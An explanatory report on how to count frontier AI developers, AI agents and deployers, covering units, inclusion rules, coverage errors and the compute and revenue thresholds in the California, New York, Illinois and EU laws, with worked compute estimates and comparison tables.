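# How to count frontier AI developers, AI agents and AI deployers

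## What is being counted, and who needs the number

Debates about AI policy often depend on three numbers: how many organisations train the most capable AI models, how many AI agents act with some autonomy, and how many organisations use AI in their own work. Statistical offices have long counted people, firms and jobs, but counting AI developers, agents and deployers is newer. Many of the figures come from companies, research groups and forecasters that compiled them for their own purposes.

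Published numbers for what sounds like the same thing can differ greatly. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) covers 22 agentic systems. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that a registry it runs for business customers held over 50 million agents (Duprey, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, 2026). *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

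All of these can be right, because their units differ. The 22 are products and designs, and a product counts once however many people run it. Microsoft's 50 million are entries in a register. Li and Bye estimate how many agents the hardware could keep running, whether or not anyone has switched them on. They base this on projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need.

Counts of developers also vary, though less widely. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, "a handful" of companies and laboratories build the most powerful systems. The same research organisation keeps a list of 33 models that, by its estimates, took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Twelve organisations made these models, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked *How many Frontier AI labs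 will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, and other users' estimate stood at six in November 2025. The first two figures differ only because 33 is a count of models and twelve is a count of organisations. The difference between twelve and six has more to do with how close to the front a laboratory must stay before people call it a frontier lab.

### From developer to end user

A model passes through several organisations before it reaches an end user, starting with the developer that trains it. A frontier model is one of the most capable or most compute-intensive general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains one. Other companies build products on models that someone else trained. Epoch AI's notes to its dataset of AI companies give the examples of Anysphere, which makes a code editor, and Perplexity, which makes a search service. A deployer is an organisation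 that uses an AI system in its own activities, whether or not it built the system. For example, a bank that puts an assistant on its customer-service page is a deployer, and the customer who types a question is the end user. Other companies supply cloud computing, chips and training data.

Few large companies operate at only one link in the chain. Google trains the Gemini models, sells other firms access to them, builds them into its own products and has its own staff work with them, so it belongs in counts of both developers and deployers. Epoch AI's notes list Nvidia under semiconductors, yet its Nemotron-4 340B is one of the 33 models on the compute list. The notes put Microsoft and Amazon under cloud computing, but the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists both as signatories to a voluntary code for companies that provide general-purpose models.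 Adding up the totals for each link will therefore count some firms two or three times.

Legal definitions divide the chain at slightly different points. In the EU's AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In SB 53, California's law on frontier models, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, according to the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The company that deploys in this sense is usually the developer, and the third party is what the previous paragraphs call the deployer.

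### Agents and training compute

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human direction, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a crashing program opens the files, runs the tests, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the tests again. It may repeat this many times before a person looks at the result. Axios' *The bot population bomb* defines agents more briefly as chatbots that can take their own actions inside digital systems.

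The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection borrowed a fuller description of agents from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by nearly 100 experts. It says that agents can delegate tasks to other agents, which matters a good deal for counting. Axios describes Gas Town, a project in which the programmer Steve Yegge showed how to orchestrate dozens of coding agents that monitor one another's work. This could be counted as one project with dozens of agents or as one agent system. The term "agent instance" helps because it refers to one running copy of an agent with its own task and context. Many instances can share a single model.

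Tools are another separate population. A tool is software that an agent can call, for instance to search a database or send an email. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted about 4,888 tools in January 2025 and about 177,000 in February 2026. The growth shows that agents can do more kinds of things, but it does not directly measure how many agents there are.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operations, and the numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a one with 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. A common approximation for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learned from), and multiplies the result by six. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters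 and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure for this model.

Compute is useful for counting frontier models because it is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. Models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason regulators increasingly use compute thresholds to identify models of interest. Third Way, an American think tank, says compute is the most common basis for legal definitions of frontier models. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California sets its at 10^26. Many developers no longer publish the information needed to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of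 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a model far above a threshold, but it can decide whether a model near the threshold is counted.

### Five choices behind a count

Every count depends on five choices, whether or not the person who publishes it writes them down.

The unit of a count is whatever adds one to the total. An investor quoted by Axios expects "a trillion agents very quickly", but nobody could check that forecast without knowing what counts as one agent. The unit also affects percentages. *How are AI agents used?* looked for signs that AI had helped to write the software that agents use, and found them in 28% of servers (programs that offer agents one or more tools) but 36% of tools. Both percentages come from the same data, and they differ only because the AI-assisted servers offer more tools on average than the others.

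An inclusion rule is the test a candidate must pass to be counted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, requires a system to meet all of its criteria for agency, at least one for impact, and all of those for practicality. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* uses a simpler test with four conditions: the system must be publicly available, be interactive, work in several steps, and call tools or execute actions. It requires public availability partly for convenience, since researchers cannot properly study a system whose details are secret. Epoch AI acknowledges that its company dataset has no formal inclusion criteria.

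Counting rules can also use thresholds that are fixed or that change over time. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out. As training runs grow, more models pass the fixed threshold, and the compute needed to qualify as frontier rises. Results depend heavily on the rule. When CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, ranked "AI companies" by several measures, Google came first by recent hires of PhDs from top American AI programmes, Microsoft by publications and IBM by patents. Siemens and Bosch, which few people would name as AI companies, also ranked high on some measures.

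The sampling frame is the list or source from which the counter draws candidates. To find its 33 models, Epoch AI searched the recent releases of leading laboratories, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository. A search of these sources will miss a laboratory that keeps its large model secret, however good the inclusion rule.

Counts in this field go out of date quickly. The newest entries on that list, such as Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025, so 33 can't be taken as the number of such models at the end of 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* avoids ambiguity about dates by applying a cutoff of 31 December 2025 to all its criteria. California's legislators expected their definitions to become outdated, so SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update them.

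The remaining problem is duplicates. Deciding when two names, accounts or companies are the same thing and must count once is called entity resolution. Epoch AI counts Llama 3.1-405B once and ignores the many variants that others have made by training it a little further. But it lists OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4o separately, although it judges that o1 and o3 both probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. A stricter counter might merge some of these. Ownership creates a similar problem for companies. CSET's ranking by PhD hires lists Google, its parent Alphabet and Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind separately in its top ten.

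### Coverage errors, stocks and flows

Coverage error is the difference between the population a count claims to describe and the one its frame contains. Undercoverage leaves out things that belong, and overcoverage includes things that don't. The European Commission's list of signatories to the EU code accurately records who signed, but it would have both errors if used as a list of frontier developers. It names 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Meta is absent even though Llama 3.1-405B is well above 10^25 FLOP. The list can also include companies that have trained nothing near the frontier, because two of the code's three chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models.

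Even a careful count has such errors near the threshold. Epoch AI names 22 further models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they used more. Its count of 33 includes Inflection-2.5, although the developer's statement pointed to about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised that figure because the model outperforms a predecessor that had reached the threshold. Errors in opposite directions may cancel in the total, but that is little help to a regulator who needs the names.

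For agents, undercoverage is probably the larger problem. Microsoft's registry includes agents built on other companies' technology, but it is a product for businesses. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people usually run on their own computers, can operate without appearing in it. Overcoverage is also possible, because a registry may list an agent that nobody has used for months.

A count can measure a stock or a flow. A stock is the number of things that exist, or are active, at one moment. A flow is the number of events over a period, such as models released this year. Microsoft's 50 million registered agents are a stock. Duprey also quotes a flow, the 7.6 billion agent activities that customers had audited to date. Dividing the activities by the agents gives about 150 per agent, but this average means very little because the activities piled up while the registry was growing, and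 some registered agents may not have been subject to audit.

Mixing stocks and flows can badly distort a trend. *How are AI agents used?* reports that by February 2026, 62% of newly created servers showed signs of AI co-authorship, compared with 28% of all servers. Quoting the figure for new servers as though it covered all of them would make most existing servers seem AI-assisted. Microsoft's figures could be misread in a similar way. In October 2025 the company claimed that customers had built over 3 million agents, as the trade publication Reworked reported, and a year later it announced 50 million. But the earlier number is a running total of agents made with two Microsoft tools, while the later one counts agents in a registry that also includes agents from elsewhere. Some of the rise is surely real, but the two numbers can't show how much.

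### Who asks for the number

Legislatures want to know how many firms a law will bind. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number for SB 53 at about five to eight. That figure is rough, because the same article says no current model meets the law's compute threshold.

Regulators need the count to plan their staffing. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed 5 to 15 providers and asked for 100 people in the unit responsible for AI safety.

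Negotiators need to know how many parties an agreement must include. A companion to the Metaculus question from dschwarz and colleagues set the threshold at three frontier labs for a joint commitment to constrain what their AI can do.

Researchers need to know how many agents exist to turn incident counts into rates. A hundred incidents among a thousand agents is a much higher rate than a hundred among fifty million. In its case for an "agentic census", the MIT Media Lab points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring what AI agents can do or how they affect the economy.

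## Defining a frontier AI developer

The most precise definitions of a frontier developer come from statutes, because a company must be able to tell whether a law applies to it. California, New York and Illinois now use almost the same wording. The European Union sets a lower compute threshold and regulates whoever puts a model on the market, which is not always the company that trained it. The Washington think tank CSIS warns in *Toward a Federal Framework* that disagreements over definitions and scope can look minor but have often held up legislation.

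### Three state laws with a shared definition

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A frontier developer is a person (legally, this includes a company) who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass that threshold.

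Under this wording, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, possibly long before it releases anything. Counting released models will therefore miss some frontier developers. A company also remains a frontier developer indefinitely, because one that trained a frontier model in 2025 and then gave up still "has trained" one.

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ...". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers. Suppose a developer's first run takes 8 × 10^25 operations and it later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model passes the threshold. The usual estimate from parameters and training tokens covers only the first run, so it would leave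 out the reinforcement learning.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a small laboratory inside a large retailer would count as large. An investor with a large stake but no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count.

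SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from their internal use of frontier models. The number of companies the law covers therefore depends on which class is being counted.

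The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same rule on later training. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". It exempts academic research by the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. Its definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which appears to exclude government laboratories.

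Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California but defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. Because the definition is in the present tense, a company that has stopped training could argue that it is no longer a frontier developer, though the drafters may not have intended this. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether a covered company complies, so audits will not find companies that wrongly believe the law does not cover them.

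### The European Union's definition

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that California took the number from President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The EU also has a lower tier. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, and those whose models have "systemic risk" have more. The latter group is the EU's closest equivalent to frontier developers.

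The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the provider's revenue. The provider can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. A list of models above 10^25 is therefore a good first guess at which providers have the Act's systemic-risk duties, but the legal list could be longer or shorter.

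Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that the EU's duties on providers begin when a provider first makes a model available in the Union. A company that trains a large model in Texas and never offers it in Europe is a frontier developer under California's definition but not a provider under the EU's.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider, but only for its modifications. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Because the threshold rises with the original's training compute, retraining that makes a company the provider of a modified small model may not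 be enough for a large one. Most companies that adapt open models use far less compute than the test requires, so it excludes thousands of them from the count.

### How New York rewrote its definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Gounardes introduced in March 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The cost was based on the company's reasonable assessment of average US cloud prices. The bill also covered any model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which a larger model or its outputs are used to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The bill's duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model for over $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier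 models.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which passed in June 2025, was somewhat narrower. A distilled model now had to cost more than $5 million in computing to count as a frontier model. The cost included only the final training run, not experiments or failed attempts.

A cost condition depends on the price of computing. Suppose one AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

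10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and costs about $139 million. At these prices any model above 10^26 also passes the cost condition. If computing becomes half as expensive, the same run costs about $69 million and its developer is outside the rule. The real threshold has then risen to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, although nobody has amended the law. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary on the bill, reads the definition as amounting to "you spent $100 million" and expects it to reach only a handful of laboratories.

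New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the compute and cost tests for a frontier model with California's definition (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). It also replaced spending on compute with revenue as the test for a large developer (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

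These changes move several kinds of company:

- A developer that passes 10^26 operations for less than $100 million is now in. This group will grow as computing gets cheaper.
- A start-up that has spent $300 million of its investors' money on computing, but has little revenue, would have had every duty under the version of June 2025. It now has only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer.
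- A corporation with billions in revenue and a single frontier model that cost $90 million moves from no duties to the full set.
- Distilled models are out unless they pass 10^26 operations themselves.

The distillation clause covered fewer companies than its wording suggests. A firm that distilled a rival's model for $6 million, and had spent less than $100 million in total, would have made a frontier model without being a large developer. The clause mainly affected big laboratories that distil their own models into cheaper versions. Removing it probably changed the number of covered models more than the number of covered companies.

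### What California wants from a better definition

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The review should aim for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a definition of "frontier developer" that applies to companies that are themselves at the frontier. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere, and follow a federal definition where one exists and suits the law's purposes.

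Its other criteria are useful to anyone defining a population of developers. Whether a company is covered should be simple to determine, and the company should be able to do so before it starts training or deploying a model. The status should also be "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". This last criterion fits the "trust but verify" ethos recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before writing the law.

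The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make changes directly, but the final law leaves them to the Legislature. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* doubts that the Legislature will always follow the department's recommendations. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's oversight for years.

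### Fixed compute thresholds

A fixed compute threshold does well on two of California's criteria. It is simple to apply, and developers usually know before training whether they will cross it, because they plan their computing budgets in advance. Outsiders have more trouble verifying whether a developer has crossed it. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that outsiders put at 10^26 operations could easily have taken anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26.

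As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the front. Better methods also let developers get the same capability from less compute. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, says this efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 four years from now. A threshold still set at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while still covering older, less efficient ones.

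Some models below California's threshold already raise concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models were below it at the time. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that these models were much easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These results concern safeguards and don't show that the models were equally capable. Brookings reports that critics also worry a company might keep a training run just under 10^26 operations to avoid the law. Counting later fine-tuning toward the total makes this harder, because the developer then has to stay under the threshold for as long as it keeps improving the model.

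### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A rule could instead cover every developer whose best model took at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. None of the four laws uses a relative rule like this, but one would come closer to the aim that SB 53 sets for its own revision, since "the frontier" is a relative idea. Epoch AI uses a relative rule, counting a model as frontier only if it ranks in the top five by training compute at release.

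This type of threshold does not need regular updates, and it keeps companies that have fallen far behind out of the count. But it can remove a company for reasons unrelated to its own models. If the leader trains a model five times larger than anything before it, several competitors may fall below a tenth of its size and drop out of the count, even though their models are no less dangerous. A top-five rule always selects five models, whether the sixth is almost as good or far behind.

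A relative threshold would be hard for developers to plan around, because it depends on rivals' training runs, which are often secret. It is also harder for outsiders to verify, because they have to estimate the compute of two models instead of one. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.2 and the errors are independent, their ratio is typically off by a factor of about 2.2^√2, or three. An error that large is tolerable in a research dataset, but it makes the ratio a weak basis for fining a company.

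### Measured capability

Since compute is a stand-in for capability, a law could instead cover any developer whose model reaches a set score on agreed tests. This would catch efficient models and successful distillations, which compute thresholds miss. The EU can designate models below 10^25 FLOP partly on this basis. SB 53 also uses capability thresholds, but large frontier developers set their own and use them to manage risks, not to determine whether the law covers them.

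The main weakness is that a developer cannot know a model's score until it has trained at least part of the model, so it may discover its legal duties late. Scores also depend on the tester. The same model does better with good tools and more attempts, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to seek the highest score. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer separates the frontier from the rest, and somebody has to write a harder one.

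Outsiders can verify a released model's capabilities without relying on the developer's account of how it was trained, as the American government did when it tested DeepSeek's models. But they usually have no way to test an unreleased model. A capability rule is therefore better for checking whether a compute threshold has missed a developer than as the only threshold in a law.

### Revenue and other properties of the company

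A company can easily determine its revenue, and on 1 January a developer already has a good idea of whether it will count as large for the coming year. Outsiders can read the accounts of listed companies, but private companies usually publish much less, and identifying affiliates requires information about ownership and control. Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold, but delay is a bigger problem with fast-growing companies. A developer that earned $300 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 would not count as large until the beginning of 2027, even if it trained its most dangerous model in 2026.

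Critics object that revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company with few customers can train a very capable model with investors' money. Brookings also mentions the worry that companies will arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. SB 53's affiliate rule blocks the simplest method, splitting one company into several under the same owner, but it does not block a partnership in which a rich company finances a laboratory without controlling it.

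The reply is that small firms need relief, because a start-up may have a few dozen employees and writing frameworks takes its engineers' time away from research, including research on safety. California's legislators wrote into the law that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

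Small companies do need relief, but the need is weaker for small frontier developers. A company's revenue matters only once it has passed 10^26 operations, which costs well over $100 million at the prices assumed above. A company that can afford such a run can probably afford to write a safety framework. The legislators referred to small companies *behind* the frontier, and they conceded in another finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The argument for relief will get stronger as computing gets cheaper and ordinary start-ups can afford 10^26 operations. For now, the lighter duties of small frontier developers are a reasonable compromise, as long as anyone counting frontier developers includes these companies.

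### Five test cases

Five imaginary companies show how much the count depends on the rule. None has affiliates, and each operates in all the places concerned. All but the last have released their models worldwide.

- The rich firm has $50 billion in revenue and a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations.
- The start-up has $20 million in revenue and a model that took 2 × 10^26.
- The retrainer has $1 billion in revenue. It took another company's open model, which had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and put 6 × 10^25 of its own into improving it.
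- The distiller has $30 million in revenue. It trained a small model on the outputs of a rival's frontier model, using 4 × 10^24 operations.
- The internal lab has $2 billion in revenue and a model that took 3 × 10^26, which only its own staff use.

Compute costs $139 million per 10^26 operations, as in the earlier example, and the largest model is assumed to use 5 × 10^26 operations. The relative rule covers models trained with at least a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25 operations. The capability rule covers models that score at least as well as a typical model trained with 10^26 operations. The revenue rule covers any AI developer with revenue above $500 million.

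| Rule | Rich firm | Start-up | Retrainer | Distiller | Internal lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York (final), Illinois | No | Yes, with lighter duties | Probably not | No | Yes, as a large developer |
| New York, June 2025 version | No | Yes | No: spent about $83 million | No: its model counts, but it spent only about $6 million | Yes: using a model counts as deploying it |
| EU, systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its modifications | Only if the Commission designates its model | No, until it offers the model in the EU |
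| Relative compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if anyone knows about the model |
| Measured capability | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes, if the distillation worked well | Probably, but only insiders can test it |
| Revenue alone | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Of the same five companies, two count as frontier developers under the current state laws, three under the EU's rule, four under the relative rule and up to five under the capability rule. Counting only large frontier developers in California gives one. Two rules can also give the same total but include different companies. The EU's rule and the revenue rule both give three, but only the rich firm and the retrainer are on both lists.

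The retrainer is the hardest case under the state laws. Its finished model took 2.1 × 10^26 operations to train, including the original run, which SB 53 counts toward the total, so the model seems to qualify as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the retrainer has used only 6 × 10^25 operations. The natural reading is that the retrainer isn't a frontier developer until its own computing passes 10^26. Illinois's definition omits the words about what the person has used, so it is more open to the reading that the retrainer already qualifies. If a court or regulator adopted that reading, anyone who slightly fine-tuned a large open model might become a frontier developer, and the count could rise from a handful to thousands. The EU's one-third test avoids this because it depends on how much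 computing the modifier added.

Under a relative rule, if a competitor trains a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26. The rich firm then no longer counts as a frontier developer, even though its model hasn't changed.

State laws can cover the internal lab more easily than outsiders can find it. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a frontier model, and it does not count a company's own use as deployment. An earlier version of New York's law did. Because this lab has high revenue, it must still publish a safety framework, which reveals that it considers itself a large frontier developer. A similar lab with revenue below $500 million would not have to publish anything, and any report it made of a critical safety incident would be exempt from California's public records law.

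## Building a list of frontier developers

To turn a definition of "frontier developer" into a count, the compiler gathers candidates from several sources, checks each one against the definition and merges names that belong to the same company. The compiler should record the evidence for each decision and the date of that evidence. The published list should also show the companies that nearly qualified, because a reader with a slightly different definition will want to add or remove some companies.

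### Gathering candidates

Epoch AI's work on large models is the best place to start. Its *AI Models* covers more than 3,500 models, and an automated search looks for new ones every week. *AI Models* labels a model "frontier" if it was in the top ten by training compute at release. Another Epoch AI page uses the top five, so anyone who borrows the label should note which page it came from.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes how Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Epoch AI took the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 results, searched Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads, and searched the web in English and 15 other languages. Chinese searches for phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many models Epoch AI had not heard of, but searches of the academic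 literature added no new models.

One study found 81 models with enough published detail to estimate their compute, and another 86 that might belong on the list but had too little detail to confirm. Including the unconfirmed models moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking of developers. A list that only accepts documented models therefore favours companies that publish the details.

To list models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven companies it knew had enough chips to train one: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked for other developers on capability leaderboards, including Chinese ones, and investigated any model that scored as well as the weaker models known to be above the threshold. Epoch AI's company database, updated on 23 November 2026, also covers revenue, funding, staff and computing capacity for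 many of the main companies.

Other candidates come from lists of companies that have made commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from around the world agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have done so. It covers 20 companies: twelve with frameworks, six that had signed the agreement but not published a framework, and IBM and Samsung, which had published something narrower. The signatories of the EU's code of practice form another list. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the forum's *Membership*.

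| Source | Size | Date | What membership shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models above 10^25 | 33 models, 12 developers | Mid-2025 | An outside estimate puts at least one model above the threshold |
| METR, safety frameworks | 12 companies | December 2025 | The company has a public policy on severe risks |
| METR, Seoul commitments | 20 companies | December 2025 | The company promised to publish such a policy |
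| European Commission, code signatories | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | September 2026 | The company chose to sign |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 companies | June 2025 | The company applied, met the criteria and pays towards the forum's work |

Epoch AI's twelve developers and METR's twelve companies with frameworks have only six names in common. METR's twelve include Magic, NAVER, G42 and Cohere, none of which has a model on Epoch AI's list. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of companies that published frameworks, also refers to "twelve frontier AI developers".

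Epoch AI's 12 developers, METR's 20 companies, the 22 that signed all or part of the EU code and the forum's six members make 60 entries but only 36 different companies. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on all four lists. ByteDance and Huawei have made no commitment on any of the lists and appear only because Epoch AI estimated their compute. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, three well-known Chinese developers, are on none of the lists, so anyone compiling a fuller one has to find them through leaderboards or the model database.

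Lists of signatories can also shrink. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code, but by September 2026 the European Commission listed 22, including xAI.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

Many developers withhold the details needed to apply a compute threshold, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to work around the missing details.

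One method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Large training runs usually manage 30–50%. The developers of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported using about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day. Epoch AI assumes a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second and a utilisation of 30%:

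2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's parameters and training data when it can, because this avoids guessing the utilisation. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which is why the usual formula multiplies by six.

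Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model that uses 40 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly put the model above California's threshold.

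When neither the hardware nor the architecture is public, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores:

1. It collects scores for models whose training compute it knows, and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates scores to compute.
3. It reads off the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's score.
4. It repeats this for all available benchmarks and takes the median.

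Training methods improve, so newer models need less compute for the same score. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It still did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high.

It also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering, which is separate from training compute. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to the training compute of the models people most want to classify.

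A model's generation is no better as a guide. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 was not. Another hundredfold increase would have taken about 10^27 operations.

### Companies near a threshold

Epoch AI labels its records by how far off their estimates may be, and aims for the true value to lie within the stated range 90% of the time. A "confident" estimate may be up to three times too high or too low, a "likely" one up to ten times and a "speculative" one up to about 31 times. An estimate shows whether a model passes a threshold only if the whole range lies on one side of it. The table shows the estimates whose ranges include the threshold.

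| Label | Error factor | Too close to call at 10^25 | Too close to call at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

Many of the models on Epoch AI's list fall in these zones. Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain are both at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% above the threshold.

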